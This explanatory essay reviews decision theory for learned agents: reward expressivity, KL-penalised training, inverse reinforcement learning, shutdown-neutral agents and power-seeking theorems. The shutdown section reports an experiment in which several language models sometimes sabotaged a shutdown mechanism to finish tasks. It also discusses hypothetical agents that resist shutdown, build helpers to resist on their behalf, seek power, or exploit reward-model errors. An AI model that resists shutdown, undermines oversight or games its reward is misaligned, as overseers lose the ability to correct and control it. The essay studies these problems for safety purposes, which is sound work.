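The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to expected utility as a model of agents that learn new concepts. Savage's theory separates beliefs from goals, but agents express both in the same concepts. A health assistant might at first understand health as weight and blood pressure, then learn the concept of chronic stress, which would change both its predictions and its goals. Savage's agent has a fixed list of states and outcomes, so learning can change only its probabilities. Ngo adds that agents often act on rules of thumb learned by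 trial and error before they have any belief about why those rules work.

He proposes a theory of *coalitional agency*, in which an agent consists of parts that compete and cooperate, and each part may have parts of its own. He argues that the usual way of combining utility maximisers, which is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, is too rigid. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, the combined agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the combined agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided.

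This example is weaker than it looks. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, the same weighted sum favours dividing the cake. Even if every slice is worth the same, Alice and Bob may both gain from agreeing to give cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, if each expects to be the cheaper one half the time. Ngo replies that such agreements reward lying about costs and tempt the loser to back out. He expects the parts to prefer procedures in which nobody gains by cheating, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

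For a whole agent, he suggests using a prediction market to form beliefs, an auction like Oesterheld and colleagues' to choose plans, and voting to set values. He conjectures that bargaining between utility maximisers would often lead to something similar, but nobody has proved this, and he calls the work tentative. It is also unclear how much conflict a trained network has to manage, because training adjusts all its parts to improve one score, whereas Alice and Bob have separate interests from the start.

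### Splitting a network's output into parts

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give part of this idea a mathematical form. They describe each part i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the next token. The logarithm of Pᵢ(o) serves as the part's utility for outcome o, because training a language model rewards high log-probabilities. The whole agent's distribution is a *logarithmic pool*,

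P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z,

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula suits neural networks well. They compute scores and convert them to probabilities with an exponential function, so adding the scores of several components gives a product of this kind.

A part benefits from joining if its expected utility under P is higher than under its own distribution. Two different parts can never both benefit when there are only two outcomes, but they can when there are three, as in this example with equal weights.

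| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second part | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Each part's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool shifts probability towards the outcome both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that if the whole instead averages the parts' probabilities directly, whenever one part gains, another loses.

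They apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. If a helpful persona gains weight while the overall output distribution stays almost the same, an opposing persona must also gain weight unless similar ones lose it. This result depends mainly on the requirement that the output barely change, and training meant to change a model's behaviour may not satisfy that requirement.

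Another of their theorems limits what we can infer from the model about real networks. Any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into two different parts, or any larger number. A successful decomposition is therefore no evidence that a network contains those parts, just as a utility function that fits some behaviour is no evidence that the agent uses it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a network.

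### What each theory drops

A promise in the auction resembles one of Appel and Kosoy's partial hypotheses, and the bidders resemble subagents. But the theories depart from Savage's at different points.

| Theory | What it drops from Savage | What it offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a set of probabilities | The sure-thing principle (P2) and the single probability | A minimum expected utility if the truth lies in the set |
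| Step-by-step forecasting and regret | Preferences over all acts, and probabilities for histories that never occur | Forecasts that pass betting tests, and rewards close to those of the best rival |
| Logical induction and bounded inductive agents | Certainty about every logical truth, and a ranking of every act at every moment | Protection against efficient exploitation in the long run |
| Subagents and coalitions | Completeness (P1), stable tastes (P3) or a fixed list of outcomes, depending on the version | Trades that no part vetoes, or procedures that the parts have reason to accept |

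Most of these theories keep a single scale of value. The worst-case rule uses one utility function, and the regret and auction theories take the rewards as given, so an agent can lack a joint probability and still pursue a well-defined goal. Only the theories of subagents and coalitions also drop the single utility function.

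## Can a goal be given to a learned agent as a utility function?

A designer who writes down a goal as a utility function supplies only one part of the Savage decomposition. The agent still needs its own probability distribution for averaging utility, and some way to find a strategy with high expected utility. It must also describe outcomes in terms that the utility function applies to. An agent that tracks only camera pixels can't use a utility function over room temperatures unless something converts the pixels into temperatures.

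A good utility function can still lead to bad results. In an example from Levine, a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza sets it down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the address.

Designers like explicit goals because an agent can combine them with new knowledge. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists test rats for this by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit.

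Goals also combine in a way that behaviours don't. Suppose a rat sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one to the left of the path, and sometimes the large cheese and a small pink one to the right. Averaging its two routes would take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If it combined the goals before planning a route, it would collect all three.

### What a reward can express

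In reinforcement learning, designers usually state the goal as a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent's score is the sum of these numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected value of such a sum.

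*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed as a Markov reward. For example, suppose a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If its state is just its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

Some tasks can't be captured by a reward that depends only on the current room and the button pressed there. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and should press red in exactly one of them. Red then green and green then red are both acceptable policies. If a reward makes both optimal, the two buttons must be equally good in the second room, because the reward there doesn't depend on what happened in the first. They must then be equally good in the first room too. Pressing red twice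 is therefore also optimal, although it fails the task.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for a Markov reward only if it consists of all the policies that choose from each state's own list of acceptable actions. No Markov reward can therefore make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

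Adding memory to the state solves the robot's problem. If the state records which button the robot pressed first, a reward of −1 for pressing the same colour again is enough. But memory makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the robot can move in four directions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies for a small environment. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will act may therefore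 be unable to choose the right reward.

According to Abel and Ho, Bowling and colleagues (2023) studied a more general setting, in which the agent sees only a stream of observations. They found that, under certain assumptions about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes, a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time. So no Markov reward can represent the preferences of a designer who can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album.

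Different rewards can also express the same goal, while a small change to a reward can change the goal completely. Suppose someone training for a marathon gets a reward of 1 for every minute by which they beat the previous day's time. They can earn rewards forever by running ten minutes slower one day and ten minutes faster the next. If they also lose 1 for every minute by which they are slower, the total is the first day's time minus the last day's, so going back and forth earns nothing. Abel and Ho cite Ng and colleagues (1999), who showed that intermediate rewards must have this kind of form to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged.

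Other ways to state goals include constraints, strict priorities between objectives, and logical formulas about what must happen and in which order. Many of these can express more than a Markov reward can. Abel and Ho point out that Markov rewards are easy to compute with, because an algorithm can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for dropping reward functions. It proposes reusable planning components that track which goals and constraints a plan meets, so people can verify the plan.

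### What training does with a reward

Even if a reward expresses the goal well, training needn't produce an agent that maximises it. Developers of language models often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise this learned reward may exploit its errors. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. For a given prompt, the training objective for the policy π is

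Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the formula that Fan (2026) proves in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*,

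π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as Ortega and colleagues' formula for limited deliberation, with α = 1/β.

Suppose the starting policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The first has reward 0, the second has reward 1, and β is 0.5. The new weights are 0.9 and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74, which give probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. An agent that maximised expected reward would always take the second action, but that would score lower under this objective than keeping the starting policy.

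| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimum (0.55, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the second action | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

With a weaker penalty, the optimum comes closer to maximising reward. At β = 0.1 it takes the second action 99.96% of the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. The prior covers texts the model might write, so it isn't a belief about the events those texts describe.

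The penalty doesn't always prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that the penalty fails to solve this problem if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. In the formula, a large error can outweigh a tiny starting probability. If the starting policy gives a bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 while all other answers score 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time.

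### What the trained policy leaves undetermined

Someone who sees only the finished policy can't tell how much of it comes from the reward and how much from the starting policy. With β = 0.5, the following three cases all produce the same policy.

| Starting policy | Reward advantage of the second action | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | 1 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0 | (0.55, 0.45) |
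| (0.14, 0.86) | −1 | (0.55, 0.45) |

In the last case, training rewarded the first action, and the policy still takes the second almost half the time out of habit.

The policy also doesn't separate how likely a result is from how much it is worth. If the reward depends on what happens after the action, only its average enters the formula. An action that gives a reward of 2 in half of all cases has the same average reward, 1, as an action that gives 5 in a fifth of all cases, so training on either can yield the same policy.

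Developers usually know more than an outside observer. If they have the starting policy and β, they can compare two responses a and b using

r(a) − r(b) = β · [ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π*(b)/π₀(b))].

This gives only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, since adding 10 to the reward of every response would leave the policy unchanged. Fan also notes that practical training methods may not reach the exact optimum. Even an exact calculation would recover only the reward used in training, which the trained agent may not represent or pursue.

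### Replacing the goal

Suppose a developer wants to give an agent a new goal but keep what it knows about the weather. Under the old goal, the agent treated an even-money bet on rain as fair. Two descriptions fit all its choices under that goal, as with Savage's state-dependent utilities. The agent may consider rain 50% likely and value money equally in all weather, or it may consider rain 20% likely and value money four times as much when it rains.

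The new goal is to grow crops. Planting outdoors yields a crop worth 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, while planting in a greenhouse yields a crop worth 0.3 either way. These utilities don't make up for the difference in beliefs, as the old ones did.

| Belief that explained the old behaviour | Expected utility outdoors | Expected utility in the greenhouse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is 50% likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | outdoors |
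| Rain is 20% likely | 0.2 | 0.3 | greenhouse |

The developer could not predict from any record of the agent's earlier choices whether it would plant outdoors. If the true chance of rain is 20%, an agent that plants outdoors loses 0.1 on average each time, even though it behaved well before. To replace the goal safely, the developer needs separate evidence about the agent's beliefs, for example from its choices under several goals.

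This also assumes the agent has a goal that somebody could replace. The two-entry umbrella policy has no separate part that contains its goal. People usually change a language model's goal by changing its instructions. This often works well enough to be useful, but an instruction isn't a utility function. The model's training determines how it interprets the words and what it does when they leave a choice open. Fitting a utility scale to the model's choices and adjusting that scale isn't enough either, because fitted utilities have so far predicted little about how well models perform tasks.

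### Learning goals from behaviour

Designers often can't write down everything people want, so some use inverse reinforcement learning to infer it from what people do. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors. In the most common version, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to

exp(k · EU(c)).

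If k is zero, the person chooses at random. As k grows, they come closer to always making the best choice.

Under this model, a mistake that someone makes regularly counts as a preference. Suppose a person hates getting wet but forgets their umbrella on nine out of ten rainy mornings. With k = 1, the inferred utility of leaving the umbrella at home is ln 9 (about 2.2) units higher than that of taking it, so a robot that relied on this inference might try to stop the person from taking the umbrella.

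If we don't assume that people choose well, we have to infer both their goals and their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. Even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation, we know only the policy p(R), and many pairs produce the same policy.

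| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| The person's real planner | The person's real reward |
| The real planner, but it first reverses the sign of the reward | The negative of the real reward |
| Always does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for everything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for everything else |

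On the second description, the forgetful person loves getting wet but plans as if they hated it, and gets soaked only because they forget the umbrella. The fourth description uses the trivial utility function, which any behaviour maximises. Every reward function fits every policy if we choose the planner to match. If we pick a reward function that fits and maximise it on the person's behalf, the result could fall short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst mistake would.

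Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help here, where they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A few extra lines of code then turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so these are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the real pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

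The real pair is probably more complex than the last three, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such differences. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the real pair has the shortest description.

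Observing people in more situations doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that we know their whole policy. Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. For example, most people would infer that someone annoyed at getting soaked had forgotten the umbrella. They assume that annoyance reveals what a person wants, and behaviour alone can't confirm this.

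Researchers have proposed several such assumptions. Some researchers model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the goals at the same time. Others start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it until it fits the behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who forgets an umbrella while planning a difficult day could then be making a reasonable trade-off. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, that biases were good shortcuts in our ancestors' environments. They objected that it seems extremely difficult to carry out and would treat evolution's goals as human goals.

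These proposals don't refute the theorem, because each adds an assumption of the kind it requires. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can still work well on many well-specified problems. For example, it is reasonable to assume that a skilled driver who stays in lane meant to. Assumptions about rationality matter much more when a system has to decide whether someone who keeps putting off a doctor's visit doesn't care about their health or needs a reminder.

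### Standards for roles

Even if we knew exactly what people prefer, their preferences might not be the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against four ideas it finds throughout work on aligning AI with human values.

| Idea | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People approximately maximise a utility function | They make systematic errors, and some of their values may not be comparable | Models of limited reasoning, and preferences with several objectives or with gaps |
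| Rational agents maximise expected utility | Rationality doesn't require it, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task |
| An aligned AI satisfies one person's preferences | These change over time and depend on context | Standards suited to the system's role |
| An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not reflect what is good or acceptable | Standards that the people affected can agree on |

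On this view, people form their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference often results from deliberation. Someone who hasn't yet decided between a well-paid job and one near their parents may have no preference that an assistant could discover. An assistant that learned a score for each job from the person's past choices would be making the decision for them. A good human adviser would help the person think it through, and the paper proposes judging such systems by the ideal of a good assistant. It treats reward functions as suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

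The proposal doesn't assume that one utility function exists for training to find, but developers still have to turn a standard into something they can train and test. If they score conversations by how well the system fulfils its role and use the scores as rewards, the problems with exploiting errors and with unfamiliar situations return. A standard also needs interpreting when its parts conflict, as honesty and tact can for a good assistant. The paper presents its alternatives as a research agenda, without claiming a decisive argument for any of them.

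### Where explicit utilities work

Systems with separate parts for beliefs, goals and planning can still have explicit utility functions. A navigation program can have a road map with expected travel times, a rule for scoring routes, and an algorithm that finds the route with the best score. If the driver wants to save fuel instead of time, the programmer changes only the scoring rule. If a bridge closes, the programmer updates the map, and the correction applies whatever the goal. The simulated agents that Richens and colleagues tested also kept their world model separate from their goals.

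But the cost function can refer only to things the map contains. A map that doesn't show scenery can't be used to find a scenic route. A map that works well for one goal may also leave out what another requires. Abel and Ho give the example of planning a drive in a town whose bike paths you know. Leaving out the paths makes planning simpler and can't change the best route by car. But if you then decide to cycle, the simplified map will mislead you.

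Learned world models can have the same gaps. Some training methods aim for models that are *value equivalent*, meaning they predict the value of different plans correctly even if they are inaccurate in other ways. Such a model is enough for the goals used to train it, but may fail when someone adds a new one. With separate modules, a developer can change the goal without retraining the whole system, but still has to check that the system's beliefs cover what the new goal depends on.

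A reward can also be useful in a system without separate modules, because it can shape behaviour without the agent representing it. The two-entry umbrella policy does as well as a planner as long as the weather follows the same pattern as in training, and its developer doesn't need to find a utility function inside it.

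## What happens to arguments about shutdown and power-seeking?

Whether an agent contains a utility function matters more for arguments that capable agents will resist shutdown and seek power than it does for the umbrella policy, because many of these arguments assume an expected utility maximiser. Some of their steps need the whole expected utility model, while others need only one or two of its axioms, or none.

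### Why an agent would care about its shutdown button

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version of the shutdown argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that wants to deliver coffee and can predict that a shutdown would stop it has a reason to avoid the shutdown. The argument assumes that the agent has a goal and can make this prediction, but it doesn't require a utility function over everything that might happen.

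*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) and one by Thornley (2024), which imply that an agent's goals will rarely be balanced so that it doesn't care whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an assistant is indifferent between earning its user $5 before a shutdown tonight and earning $8 before a shutdown tomorrow. Raising either amount alone breaks the tie. If tomorrow's total rises to $9, the assistant must prefer the later shutdown and has a reason to delay. If tonight's total rises to $6 instead, it must prefer the earlier shutdown and has a reason to cause it.

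This reasoning requires an agent that can tell better results from worse ones, as any useful agent must, and whose preferences are transitive and complete. Completeness means that an agent with no preference between two options is indifferent between them, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. The reasoning doesn't require independence or a single probability distribution, so using a set of distributions doesn't exempt an agent. To infer resistance from a preference, we must also assume that the agent can influence the button without sacrificing too much. An agent that cares about the future may make that sacrifice long before anyone tries to press the button.

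Resistance to shutdown also occurs in systems whose choices fit the axioms badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks learned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's prompt. Fixed utilities for finishing tasks and for obeying instructions wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. A learned tendency to complete tasks, combined with sensitivity to wording, seems at least as good an explanation.

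### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's solution gives up completeness between options that differ in when the agent shuts down. A *trajectory* is the agent's course of states and actions up to shutdown. His condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Under POST, the assistant would always take $9 tomorrow over $8 tomorrow, but would choose randomly between either of them and $5 tonight.

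In practice an agent can't be certain when it will be shut down, so it chooses between gambles. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown leaves it with one fewer paperclip.

| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

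An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

He calls this property *Neutrality*: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. He derives it by extending POST from trajectories to gambles and adding a principle about what an agent will give up to change the odds. Someone who has no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one won't give up a paperclip to make the long one more likely. If the agent also never picks an option when it prefers another available one, it never resists shutdown in situations where resisting means giving something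 up in this sense.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality does not determine many ordinary choices. For example, an agent might want to increase its user's bank balance and face a 1% chance of early shutdown whatever it does.

| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take profit now | $1 | $1 | 2 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 | 3 |

Neither option is better in both cases. Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, settles the choice. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X if shutdown comes after l steps. An expected utility maximiser and a neutral+ agent then maximise different sums over all lengths l:

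expected utility: Σ P(l | X) · u_l(X)

Neutrality+: Σ u_l(X).

Thornley derives the second formula by assuming that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among gambles over lives of the same length. This gives a separate utility scale for each length. To put the scales in common units, trainers make the agent indifferent between two coin flips, one that yields an extra dollar only in a short life and one that yields it only in a long life. When the two lengths are equally likely, the agent must then accept losing any amount of utility in one to gain the same amount in the other.

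In the example, investing yields $0 in a short life and $3 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers that to an even gamble between a short life with $0 and a long one with $2.80. Moving $1.20 from the long life to the short one gives an even gamble between $1.20 and $1.60, which the agent likes equally well. Both amounts exceed the $1 from taking the profit now, so by Neutrality the agent prefers this second gamble to taking the profit. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the profit.

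A neutral+ agent acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it shuts down, although its actual beliefs about this can be accurate. Designers can also choose the scales so that early shutdown gets little weight, as if they had fixed the probability of early shutdown in advance. The agent therefore has utilities and beliefs, but its choices don't depend on its own probabilities for shutdown.

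Whatever a competent agent does once deployed, every trajectory length will have at least a small probability, and the agent's preferences between such gambles are complete. But those preferences violate the independence axiom. Thornley accepts that this exposes the agent to money pumps and might give it a reason to change its own preferences, but he expects changing them to be difficult, use a lot of resources and be easy to notice. For money pumps that exploit incomplete preferences, he again answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it.

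### Training such agents, and what could go wrong

The training method lowers the reward for repeating the same length. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, can make each one short or long, and can't remember its last choice. It gets a reward of 1 for the first round and 1 for the second, but the second reward drops to 0.5 if both rounds are the same length. Always choosing long rounds earns 1.5. Tossing a coin each time earns 1.75 on average, the most that any policy without memory can earn.

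*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this method to train deep reinforcement learners in small grid worlds, where pressing a button prolongs the game. The agents scored close to the maximum for usefulness and for choosing each game length equally often. This shows that a neural network can learn the behaviour in a simple environment, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, whose choices can change with the order of the options or an irrelevant remark. A chatbot might pick at random in training because it doesn't distinguish between the options, then consistently prefer one when they are described differently. Thornley's proofs also cover only agents that always take a preferred option, so a system that samples its answers could at best be expected to resist shutdown rarely, rather than never.

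Even an agent that satisfies the conditions perfectly can be reckless, because it ignores how its acts affect the timing of shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent earns $2 by stealing or $1 by honest work, but theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. If the agent stays on, it earns another $100. Work has an expected total of $100 and theft only $3, yet the neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That works if someone can undo the theft, but less well if the reckless act does permanent damage.

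An agent can also have a reason to make late shutdowns follow good outcomes more often. Suppose it has earned $2 and expects a report that is equally likely to be good or bad. After a bad report, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. After a good one, it has an 80% chance of early shutdown with no further earnings, and otherwise earns $3 more and shuts down late. If it builds a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after a good report, the chance of early shutdown after that report falls to 20%. Its average total given a late shutdown rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more late shutdowns now follow good reports. Its total given an early shutdown stays at $2. If the agent gives the early and late cases equal weight, it will build the robot when doing so costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive enough in practice to deter the agent,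 and the cheapest ones to be visible. Both expectations depend on the agent's surroundings rather than on its preferences.

An agent can be indifferent to how long it runs before shutdown and still take care to avoid accidents that would make it less useful, such as being hit by a car. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown.

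### Deferring to a person

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing it exactly. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 or −8 to the human with equal probability, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of 1. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 5, because the human blocks the plan when it is bad. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 4/9. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 1, deferring to a fallible human is worth only 1 − e, so the robot acts without asking. If asking lowers the utility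 at all, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a human who always judges correctly. In the paper's 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

Making robots uncertain about what humans want therefore doesn't require dropping any axiom of expected utility theory. The robot defers because it maximises expected utility, and it needs a good probability distribution over what the human wants.

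The paper next recommends dropping completeness for the human's preferences. A robot that assumes the human has one utility function treats forced choices between incomparable options as partly error. If it has no uncertainty, it concludes that the human is unreliable and stops deferring. If people may say that options are incomparable, the robot can represent their preferences with several utility functions, and deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives according to all of these functions. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because it permits the robot to defer but doesn't require it to. An uncertain robot may also defer when the human's answers look noisy, so incomplete preferences aren't strictly necessary for deference.

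The last recommendation drops continuity. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 30. It obeys when three tasks remain, since they are worth 90, but disobeys when four remain, since they are worth 120. Any finite bonus fails if enough tasks remain. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot couldn't choose among them. The paper proposes a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options by obedience first and uses the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are complete and transitive, but no single number can measure both obedience and work, because no amount of work outweighs disobedience.

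Strict priority is awkward to apply when outcomes are uncertain. The paper notes that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, because driving always carries some risk. The paper considers the shutdown rule easier because the instruction is clear, but a robot that puts the probability of obedience first could spend all its time checking that its shutdown mechanism still works. The model also takes the human's instruction as given, so it doesn't rule out a robot persuading the human never to give that instruction. The paper recommends building the priority in, since examples of human preferences may not teach it reliably, but how to do that in a trained network remains an open problem.

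### Power as a larger set of options

The claim that agents will resist shutdown is a special case of the broader claim that power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) makes the broader claim precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries over final outcomes, and a position gives more power if it offers a larger set. He then asks what an expected utility maximiser will do if its utilities are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

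On the simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every outcome the other does and at least one more. Suppose one path lets the agent choose outcome A or B, and another lets it choose A, B or C. If its utilities are all different, C is its favourite a third of the time, and it must take the second path to get it. Otherwise the paths are equally good and it picks at random, so it takes the more powerful path two-thirds of the time overall. Survival fits this definition if we assume a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

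A stricter definition requires the larger set to extend the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. An agent with the larger set can take its best plan from the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Unless it is indifferent among all outcomes, it will certainly choose the more powerful position, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

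Real choices usually close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent might choose between ruling one out and making one more likely.

| | Expected utility if all outcomes but one are worth 1 | Expected utility if only one outcome is worth 1 |
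|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of power, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. But nearly every expected utility maximiser is attracted to near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless gaining it requires giving up too much or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney's result is therefore much more informative about agents with a realistic chance of such power than about agents in a world of many competing powers.

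An agent can also have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that any member suggests, each member has absolute power over the topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Assuming random goals is separate from assuming expected utility maximisation, and developers don't choose goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers only goals compatible with what the agent learned in training. For each such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, the proof rearranges the rewards of states the agent never visited to construct n others that favour avoiding shutdown. So at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% if n is 9. But the result assumes that the new situation shares no states with training and that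 the agent acts optimally for its goal. The share of goals also doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each one.

### Which steps survive without expected utility

Tarsney explicitly assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts that coherence arguments justify this. His proof that a larger set of options is never worse requires an agent that can pick its favourite plan and carry it out. His proof that extra power in every direction is strictly better requires only that the agent prefers to shift probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Many agents that violate the axioms of expected utility still meet these conditions.

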